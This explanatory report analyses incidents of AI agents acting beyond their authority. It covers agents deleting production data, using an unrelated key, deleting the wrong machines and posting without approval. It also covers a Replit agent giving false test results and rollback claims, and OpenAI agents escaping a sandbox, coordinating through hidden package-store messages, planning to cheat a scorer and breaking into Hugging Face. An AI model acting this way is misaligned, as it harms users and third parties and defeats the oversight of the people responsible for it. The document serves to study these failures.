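The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. Vanlightly, who writes about software, recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered his data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide describes a rollback that covers database changes. The agent had also fabricated test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*.

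The false statement about the rollback may not have been a lie, since the model may have had no information about the feature and generated a plausible answer. But if Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Most of this account comes from his own posts. Tom's Hardware also reports that Replit's chief executive apologised.

### A borrowed key at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The company's coding agent was the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it encountered a credential that did not match.

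*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The agent looked for another key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosts its systems. The agent used it to send Railway a command to delete a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

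Railway agrees on the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system accepted the command as it would have accepted one from an automated script. The key gave access to everything in the account, the widest level Railway offers. Crane says that Railway had no narrower keys and gave no warning of what this one could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but admits that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the older route that the agent used deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.

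The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices to collect cars, but the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. His post about it drew more than 6.8 million views.

The permanent loss was much smaller than that post suggested. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced on Sunday, two days after the deletion, that he had the data back. Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and its chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once he was in contact with Crane. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the older route.

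Crane also asked the agent for an explanation and published its reply, which he calls a confession. The agent cited a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them. (Git is a program that tracks versions of code.) Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover it. But that makes little difference to whether the agent had authority to delete the volume, since nobody had asked it to delete any volume or use the domain key.

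The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A correct guess would have spared the customers, but the agent would still have deleted a volume that nobody had told it to touch. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to an angry question. The record of the command it sent is much better evidence of what it did.

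### Unrequested clean-up by GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's new flagship model. Within days, developers complained that it had deleted their files. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, said it had removed almost everything on his Mac. Another developer, Joey Kudish, also lost files but had backups, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases*.

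A third developer, Bruno Lemos, asked only for a small set of test data to try out an app on his own machine. The model produced the data and ran its tests. It then began clean-up operations he had not requested, and he lost his production database. The model could not restore it, but Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier. 鹭羽 (2026) reported these details in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

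Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of Codex deleting users' files, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Most commonly, the user had given Codex full access to the computer and was running it without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to point HOME, the setting that tells programs where a user's files are, to a temporary folder. It deleted the real home folder instead, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake". He did not explain further, but the change may have applied to only one command, so that a later command to delete HOME deleted the user's files.

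This explanation fits Shumer's case, since he lost his home folder. It is less convincing for Lemos's, because a production database doesn't usually sit in a developer's home folder, and Lemos had never asked for the clean-up.

鹭羽 recounts a case from the system card that occurred during OpenAI's internal use. A user asked Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where the user had said they would be. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly deleted their working files. It stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. OpenAI attributed this to Sol reading its instructions too loosely and tending to treat a deletion as allowed if nobody had expressly forbidden it. Sol did this more than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

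In August, OpenAI changed Codex to check the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). This check should catch a command aimed at the home folder by accident, but it may help less when the model has picked the wrong target on purpose, as it did with the three machines.

### Advice on Meta's internal forum

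In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to internal documents seen by The Information. By following the agent's flawed advice, the employee exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it.

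The exposure lasted for over two hours, and Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level (ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*). Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled", which is a narrower claim than saying that nobody could see the data. Anyone who read the data before access was closed would still know what it contained.

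The agent used its access only to read a question and post a reply. The permission to open up the data belonged to the employee. The missing checks were the engineer's approval before the agent posted and some review of the change that exposed the data.

Posting the answer was rogue behaviour, but the data was exposed mainly because the advice was bad. If the engineer had read the answer, believed it and posted it himself, the same data could have leaked without any agent exceeding its authority. By posting on its own, the agent removed one chance for a person to notice the error.

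### The AWS outage and Amazon's reply

The parties disagree most about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes to a system that customers use. As relayed by The Decoder, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" as the best course, and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on a change, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected because of a human error (The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*).

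Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. None of these accounts mentions lost data. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

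The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible, while the newspaper's sources described why it happened. Amazon did not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. If Kiro did, "coincidence" is the wrong word, even though an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage.

The two-sign-off rule suggests that AWS had not agreed to let Kiro make such a change without review, which would put the deletion outside Kiro's authority. But the sources are unnamed, and their account does not establish exactly what the engineers had approved. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the configuration.

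### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the agent had more access than its task required. A key for managing domains could delete a database, Kiro had the permissions of the engineer who ran it, and Codex had free access to an entire computer. Most of this was standing access, which stays active whether or not the current task needs it.

The boundary between testing and real operations was clear to the people in these three cases, but it did not stop the agents' commands. Lemkin's agent was building an app and could reach live data. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but the key it found also worked in production. Lemos wanted test data for his own machine.

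The deletions took effect immediately, but few were permanent. Lemkin, Crane and Lemos all recovered because the agent had not destroyed every copy of their data. Their final losses therefore depended more on their backups than on how badly the agent had behaved. Lemos would have been much worse off if his backup had been a week old instead of an hour old.

False reports are less typical than the Replit case might suggest. Sol told Shumer that it had caused a serious loss of data and had stopped the process once it noticed. In September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,218 of a developer's live files and then told him, "stop and read this. I broke something." TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, which reported the story, is based on a single Reddit post that has since disappeared. An owner who has just lost a database can't tell from the agent's message alone whether it is true or, like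 the one Lemkin received, false.

### Whether a careless script could have done the same

Amazon's reply contains a serious objection to treating any of this as new. Administrators have always deleted things by mistake, both by hand and through badly written scripts. On this view, the lesson is the familiar one about permissions and backups, and calling the agent "rogue" makes an operating error sound more unusual than it is.

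The objection is right in some cases. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a script to clear up temporary files his agents left behind. A test of the script correctly identified his home folder as one it must not delete. The clean-up step after the test then deleted that folder, because the code used the same variable name for the path being tested and the path to clean up. Guillemot lost 700 GB, though he recovered most of it from other records (Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*).

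A human programmer could easily have made that mistake. The same is true of the mistake that deleted the 48,218 files, in which a clean-up routine followed Windows "junctions", folders that point to files kept elsewhere. Both deletions count as rogue under the working definition, but calling them rogue does little to explain them, and an engineer would treat each as a bug to find and fix.

The objection is much weaker for the three virtual machines. A script written to delete machines 1, 2 and 3 would have failed to find them, returned an error and stopped. It would not have deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead unless someone had programmed that step.

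The PocketOS case is similar. To cause that loss with a script, a programmer would have had to write code that responds to a failed credential by searching unrelated files for another one and using it to delete a volume. It is hard to imagine anyone writing that, or a colleague approving it. The agent put those steps together while it was running, so nobody had a chance to read them first.

An excessive permission matters more when an agent can use it. A script uses only the permissions its author wrote into it. As long as PocketOS used the domain key only for domains, the key's power to delete databases would have mattered only if someone stole it or made a mistake. Once an agent could read the file containing the key, it could use that power whenever it got stuck and looked for a way around the problem.

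An agent is more like a hurried contractor than a script, because it chooses what to do next, and a contractor might well have taken the same key. Abdelwahab argues that people still differ from agents because they know what "production" means even when the software treats it like any other environment, and because they stop and ask for help when they make a mistake. The second claim is too general, because Sol stopped by itself on Shumer's Mac, although it carried on with the virtual machines until the user objected.

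Abdelwahab also says that an agent using Railway's newer connector cannot go rogue, because the connector offers only a fixed set of tools. This restriction does rule out many bad choices, including the one made at PocketOS, but an agent with a legitimate tool for changing a service can still use it on the wrong service.

Amazon's point about access holds in nearly all of these cases, since tighter permissions would have prevented or reduced the damage. But it doesn't explain why the agent used its access as it did. If a company corrects the permissions on one role, the agent may still find another way around the next obstacle using the permissions it has left.

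### How little anyone knows about frequency

Like METR's list of incidents, these cases don't show how often such incidents happen. OpenAI mentioned a "handful of reports" but didn't say how many Codex sessions deleted nothing. The Indian Express noted that no statistically reliable evidence showed the model was to blame, since many other things can affect how such a system behaves.

Public databases don't contain the missing number. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary of press coverage, groups several developers' losses together. A count of such entries measures what journalists wrote about, and journalists heard of these cases largely by luck. The founders Lemkin, Crane and Shumer posted about their own losses, and the AWS and Meta cases became public through unnamed employees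 and internal documents.

Even people who can see a company's records may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. In March 2026 an internal Amazon document about outages in its retail business cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting about the outages, according to CNBC's reporting, summarised by Fortune (2026). Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. A newspaper covering the outages corrected some of its initial claims. If a survey asked how many AI incidents Amazon had suffered, different employees could sincerely give different answers.

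Companies that sell security tools often publish surveys of this kind. They profit when the risk looks large, and their respondents may be customers or people already worried about the subject. Even in a more careful survey, the usual question of whether a company has had an incident in the past year would be a problem.

Suppose a large company runs an agent 10,000 times a day, and the agent does something destructive once in a million runs. The company has about a 97% chance of at least one incident in a year. A small firm runs a worse agent only ten times a day. That agent does something destructive once in 10,000 runs, so the firm's chance is about 31%. If a survey asked companies like these whether they had had an incident in the past year, a much smaller share of the small firms would answer yes, even though their agent is 100 times more likely to do something destructive on each run.

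A useful rate would need the number of runs, an agreed definition of an unauthorised act, and reviewers who read a random sample of the logs, including those from days when nobody complained. OpenAI's simulated Codex tasks provide the number of runs, but not for real work. Without such a review of its own logs, a company can't count the unauthorised acts that did no visible harm, such as an agent borrowing a colleague's key and then restoring everything it changed.

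## How autonomy, speed and scale spread a failure

The risk from a rogue agent depends on how often it oversteps and how far the damage spreads before somebody stops it. Damage can spread far because agents work without a person approving each step, they act faster than people, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Ordinary software can have the same properties, and one of the best-documented failures of this kind involved no AI.

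### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing program sent the market a huge number of orders that nobody wanted. The cause was an incomplete software update, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the SEC, the US market regulator.

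Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which then had nothing to stop it. In 2012 Knight wrote a new function to replace Power Peg and used the same setting to turn it on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth.

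When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unintended positions and lost over $460 million on them. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

No outsider was involved, and Knight's access to the exchanges was valid throughout. The router made no choices, so it was not an agent, but losses caused by an agent could grow in the same way.

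### Autonomy and the missing stops

A person doing a job by hand pauses to read a result, ask a colleague or wait for a signature. Each pause is a chance to notice a mistake. If three reviewers work independently and each catches half of all bad steps, only one bad step in eight gets past them, so removing all three lets through eight times as many.

Knight did not have a second technician review the update, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident. The agent at Meta likewise posted bad advice on an internal forum without waiting for the engineer's approval.

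Agents remove more of the pauses between steps than earlier software did, because they also decide what to do next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs. The median error passed through five recorded steps before anything visibly went wrong. Typically, an agent formed a false belief about the task and sent it to another agent, and the belief then led to an action. In 85 of the runs, the error crossed from one part of the system into another, for example from an agent's notes into a message.

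In 90% of the failed runs of Magentic-One, one of the systems in that study, there was evidence contradicting the error, but the agents did not use it. A person reading along might have noticed that evidence. But the sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents find and correct their own mistakes.

A pause also helps only if somebody pays attention. From 8:01 on the morning of the accident, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. A manager who approves 300 harmless requests a day may likewise approve the next one without reading it.

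### Speed and the time to a stop

A simple formula gives the harm that a faulty system does before someone stops it:

harm = actions per minute × harmful share × minutes to detection and shutdown × loss per harmful action

Suppose an agent updates 20 customer accounts a minute and gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs £50 to correct. If someone stops the agent after an hour, its errors will cost an average of 20 × 0.01 × 60 × £50 = £600. A clerk with the same error rate updates one account a minute, and a colleague notices the problem after ten minutes. The clerk's errors cost £5 on average. The agent's errors cost 120 times as much because it works 20 times as fast and runs six times as long before anyone steps in.

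The time a failure lasts includes both detection and shutdown. At Knight, which lost an average of about $10 million a minute, the delay was mostly in the shutdown. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. They left the router connected to the exchanges while they tried to find the cause, because Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second, too quickly for a person to react but not for an automatic cut-off.

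The formula works best for many small losses of similar size. It is of little use for the deletion at PocketOS, where a single command did the damage in nine seconds. Faster detection might have helped the company recover sooner, but only a control that acted before the command ran could have prevented the deletion. The loss per action can also grow with time, for instance if bad records reach the backups.

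### Scale and shared faults

Rare faults become routine at a large enough scale. A filing agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks will fail about 10 times a day if it handles 10,000 tasks a day. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one failure a day is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. The number of daily failures would nearly always be between 4 and 16, so the company could plan for them and employ somebody to repair the damage.

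That calculation assumes that tasks fail independently. But copies of one model have the same weights and often the same instructions, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead others. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs because each run contained the same misleading name.

In the extreme case, all 10,000 tasks fail on one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other 999. The average is still 10 failures a day, but the chance of any failure on a given day falls from 99.995% to 0.1%. The chance of at least one such day in a year is about 31%. A company that tested the agent for three months would probably see no failures.

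A weak correlation is enough to change the picture. For n tasks with failure rate p, the variance in the number of failures is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

where r is the correlation between any two tasks. With r = 0, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is about 3 failures. With r = 0.01 it is about 32, although the average is still 10. In one standard statistical model with these numbers, the beta-binomial, about 63% of days have no failures at all, and a few days have very many.

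Correlated errors also make review less effective. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, 1% of errors get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, 10% get past both.

Knight's staff spread an isolated fault in one attempt to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the same switch turned on Power Peg there too, and the flood of orders got worse.

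A single repair can fix a weakness that every copy shares, whereas employees have to be retrained one by one. OpenAI, for example, made Codex check the target of a deletion command. But until somebody finds the fault, running more copies multiplies the harm. Fifty copies of the account-updating agent would do £30,000 of damage in an hour, compared with the clerk's £5. Even if the agents were ten times as accurate as the clerk, they would still do £3,000.

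### When one failure causes the next

So far, each failure has been a separate event or the result of a common cause. In a cascade, one system's failure brings down others, which may bring down more. Let R be the average number of further systems that each failed system brings down. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

When R is 0.8, the first failure causes 0.8 more on average, those cause another 0.64, and so on, for an expected total of 5 including the first. The expected total rises to 10 at R = 0.9 and 20 at R = 0.95, so a few extra connections can add many failures when R is already close to 1. When R is above 1, the cascade may still die out early by chance. Otherwise it grows until someone intervenes or there are no systems left to affect. At R = 1.5, the expected total after ten rounds is about 171.

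These sums treat the systems as alike and independent, which company systems rarely are. Suppose a company has 100 systems. One is a login service whose failure would bring down 80 others, and the remaining 99 bring down nothing. On average, a failure brings down R = 0.8 other systems, so the formula predicts a total of 5 failures. But a failure that starts in a random system has a 99% chance of taking down only that system and a 1% chance of the worst case, in which 81 go down, so the true average is 1.8.

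#### OWASP's "Cascading Failures"

OWASP's list of risks for AI agents includes "Cascading Failures" (ASI08). In Sotiropoulos's summary, a single fault or malicious event spreads across connected agents, and their automatic actions amplify the harm. In his example, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for the start of an attack. Other defensive agents accept the alert and follow their set procedures, shutting down services and isolating parts of the network, which causes an outage even though nobody has attacked the company.

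SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, lists signs of such a failure, including rapid spread, effects that cross from one customer's data or systems to another's, and feedback loops that repeat an unsafe action. The false alert could easily produce such a loop, because shutting down a service could cause a burst of failed connections, which the first agent may mistake for more of the attack.

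ASI08 describes how a failure spreads, regardless of how it began. The failure could start with a hijacked agent, a rogue agent, or a mistake by an agent acting within its authority.

#### One key and three systems

Access can spread a failure too. Suppose a garden-furniture company keeps its prices in one database. The web shop, the warehouse system and the invoicing system all read it with the same key. The company also gives that key to an agent tasked with reducing the prices of 40 discontinued products.

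At 9:00 the agent's first change fails because of a format error. The database stores prices in pence, but the agent concludes that it should use pounds and converts the whole table. The stored price of an £80 chair goes from 8,000 to 80. The key permits this change, although the agent's authority covers only the 40 products.

By 9:05 the shop is selling the chair for 80p because it still reads the numbers as pence. The warehouse system prints the labels and the invoicing system charges 80p, and both are working correctly. At 9:40 a packer asks why so many chairs are going out, and at 9:50 an engineer cancels the key. If the shop took ten orders a minute and lost £79.20 on each, those 45 minutes cost the company £35,640.

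The agent took one wrong action, and the shop repeated the effect of that action 450 times. A monitor counting the agent's actions would have detected nothing unusual.

Cancelling the key stops the agent, but it also shuts down the shop, the warehouse system and the invoicing system, because they all log in with it. An engineer who knows this may hesitate, and each minute of delay costs another £792. If the agent had had its own key, limited to the 40 products, it could not have converted the table, and the engineer could have cancelled that key without hesitating.

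Keys can also spread without anyone deciding to share them. Sotiropoulos describes a coding agent that holds a powerful key to a code repository and leaks the key to a less privileged agent when handing over a task. An attacker then tricks the second agent into using the key. The second agent could also misuse the key with no attacker involved, and a company that cancelled only the first agent's access would miss the second agent.

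### Experiments on how errors spread

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors cascade among cooperating agents in six popular frameworks, which are software kits for running several agents together. Each group had three or four agents with roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer. The researchers gave one agent standing instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source, then counted how many agents relied on it.

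In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the false notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. Including a reviewer did not reliably stop the spread. Where agents shared a group chat, the error reached all of them within three steps.

In the two frameworks where a supervisor directs the workers, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent. When it began with a worker, the rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. As with the login service, an average over all the agents would hide the agent that matters most.

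Xie and colleagues also derived a threshold much like R. An error should spread if the chance of it passing along a link, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are connected, exceeds the rate at which agents drop it. In one group chat of four agents, they estimated a 0.26 chance of passing it on, a connection measure of 3 and a drop rate of 0.10. The product, 0.78, is nearly eight times the drop rate, so the error should spread quickly, and about 76% of the agents adopted it.

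The threshold detects errors that circulate and reinforce themselves, but an error can also do plenty of harm by travelling once from the first agent to the last. In a one-way chain, where each agent only passes work forward, the connection measure is zero, so the formula predicts no growth. Yet the false notice reached every agent in MetaGPT, which works as such a chain. The researchers call the measure a heuristic and not a calibrated prediction.

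The planted notice was also unusually persuasive, because developers train models to follow their standing instructions. In a separate experiment, the researchers put a false claim into an ordinary message. When they stated the claim plainly, it rarely reached the final result, although it did in 46.7% of runs on one set of calculation problems. When they presented it as company policy, it reached the final result in 85% to 100% of runs in most settings outside CrewAI. An agent's accidental error reaches other agents in the expected format and from a source they trust, so it may spread more like the policy message than the plain one, but the experiments did not test this.

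Self-review helped little. When agents checked their own messages before sending them, the final result was free of the false claim in only 32% of runs. An agent that reviews its own work has the same blind spots it had when it wrote it.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found a more hopeful result. They had chains of two or three models answer questions on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the question and all earlier answers. Over 500 runs, unsupported claims became less common along the chain. In the three-model chains, the score for such claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, where 0 is best. Only 7.3% of the claims tracked between models got worse. But factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later models deleted or wrongly changed true statements.

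This is weaker evidence of correction than it looks. The reported average score for GPT-5.3 matches the average for the first position in the chain, and Llama 3's matches the average for the third, so the models seem to have worked in the same order every time. Llama 3 may make fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3 in any position, which would mean that the difference in scores is partly due to the models and not to correction.

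The two studies are compatible even if the correction is real. A model can check a false statement about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but its training gives it no way to check a notice that the company has moved its data. Much of what agents tell each other at work is like that notice, such as whether a manager has approved an order or which database is live. In those cases, adding another agent to the chain helps only if that agent can look up the answer somewhere else.

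Companies may be able to find weak points in their agent workflows before a failure. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors and used this to predict how errors would spread through whole workflows. In tests on three Qwen models and six workflows, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results (1 is a perfect ordering), compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. Such predictions would help a company decide which workflow to repair first, but the tests used knowledge and reasoning questions, and a workflow that spends money or deletes files may behave differently.

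### Normal accidents

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time. The second is tight coupling, meaning that events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the system's design, not because they happen often.

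Knight fits this description. The firm kept old code, moved a counter, reused a switch and missed a server. If it had avoided any one of these errors, Power Peg would not have run out of control that morning. The exchanges filled the orders at once, and the staff misunderstood how these errors had combined, so their repair made the problem worse.

One objection is that Knight was careless. The SEC lists simple precautions the firm could have taken, such as reviewing the update a second time or comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. On this view, better management could have prevented the accident, and explaining it doesn't require a theory of complex systems.

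This accident was preventable, as the objection says, but the missing check is much easier to name afterwards. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm guarded against that particular mistake, which did nothing to prevent the next one, and the regulator criticised it for reacting so narrowly. A spending limit that cuts off orders would have worked in both cases, because nobody has to predict the cause.

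Agents add to complexity in Perrow's sense. In 26 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a second, unrelated fault contributed to the failure. Companies can control coupling more easily. Railway added slack after the PocketOS incident by extending its 48-hour delay on deletions. An agent can still give the wrong command, but a person now has two days to reverse it.

### What agents add to ordinary automation

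Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, while an agent usually has to wait for a model's output before each new step, so speed is not the main difference between them. Agents are still faster than the people whose work they take over, and they can write ordinary scripts that run at full machine speed. One script that Claude had written deleted 700 GB of Sebastien Guillemot's files.

A bigger difference is that an agent varies its actions. Power Peg repeated one action, so a simple rule against duplicate orders would have caught it. An agent that meets an obstacle may try a different command, key or machine. Each attempt can look new and reasonable, so a rule that checks for repetition may never catch it.

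Agents also accept a much wider range of input than conventional programs. A program that expects a number will usually reject a paragraph of text, which stops the error from spreading. Adversa AI, a security vendor, argues that natural language weakens this safeguard because one agent's faulty output can still be readable input for the next. The vendor has a commercial interest in this claim, but the false notice in the framework experiments did spread this way.

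This flexibility can also help. Unlike Knight's router, an agent could have checked why it was buying the same shares again, and if it had read the 97 emails, it might have connected them with that week's update. Companies can't rely on this, however, since GPT-5.6 Sol stopped itself on Matt Shumer's Mac but not on the wrong virtual machines.

Agents can create connections while they run, and this is the hardest difference to plan for. Knight's engineers could in principle have fully mapped the router, its servers and the exchanges. But a map of PocketOS's systems would not have linked a routine staging task to the production database, because that link did not exist until the agent found the key. Agents can also connect with each other this way, as OpenAI's did when they began leaving messages in a store meant for software packages.

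## An approved agent at one company, an intruder at another

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a hacking test set by OpenAI and got out of their sandbox. Messages they had been leaving in a store for software packages led to the break-in. OpenAI had approved the agents but Hugging Face had not, so they look like rogue agents to OpenAI and outside attackers to Hugging Face.

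### What OpenAI asked for and what access it gave

In the ExploitGym test, each agent received a program with a known flaw, running on a separate machine called the target. The agent had to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let all three investigate the incident on its premises.

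Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Each agent had its own sandbox, where it could run commands and install software packages. The agent had no direct internet connection, so the packages came from an internal store running Artifactory, a commercial product. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from one another. It had also switched off its usual safety filters to measure the models' full ability.

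Each agent was therefore authorized only to attack one target in one way and to fetch packages for that purpose. Many could not succeed within those limits. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw.

### From a note to a message board

The first messages date from two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note in the package store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found similar notes and added their own. According to OpenAI, they used a shared credential that the company had issued for fetching packages and exploited no vulnerability.

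In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. Their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. It also removed the shared credential from new runs, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

The board that led to Hugging Face was therefore a new one that didn't depend on the old credential. On 8 July, agents discovered that the minimal access needed to install packages also let them create folders, and that they could put messages in the folders' names. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

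Some of the early messages on the board were about legitimate solutions, but the agents soon began discussing how to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent the next several days looking for a way to defeat one.

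The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and sent out hundreds of assignments. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents also agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the results.

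### Inside Hugging Face

The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package store to reach the internet. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July, agents used exposed credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to get into its servers.

The agents ran commands on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's live site. Less than 13 hours after first running commands on a worker, they had administrator-level access to several clusters, groups of machines that a company manages together. OpenAI also reports that they downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

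About 700 agents took part. After the first agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, over 90% of 533 agents already active on the board quickly changed course and joined the attack.

The attack had mostly subsided before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know which.

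Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counts about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, as quoted by the link blog skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026). The count begins two days before the agents first got into the servers, so it includes a good deal of preparation. The 70,000 messages and files are a different measure, because agents sent those to one another and not to Hugging Face.

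The agents' activity may have begun even before 9 July. In September, an independent researcher told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site from 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence found no sign that the earlier probing led to a breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

The agents had far more access than they used. According to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to concern ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. An ordinary thief with administrator-level access would probably have looked for something easier to sell, so their choice is good evidence that they were still working on the test. Hugging Face still had to treat everything within their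 reach as exposed.

### Solutions or the scorer

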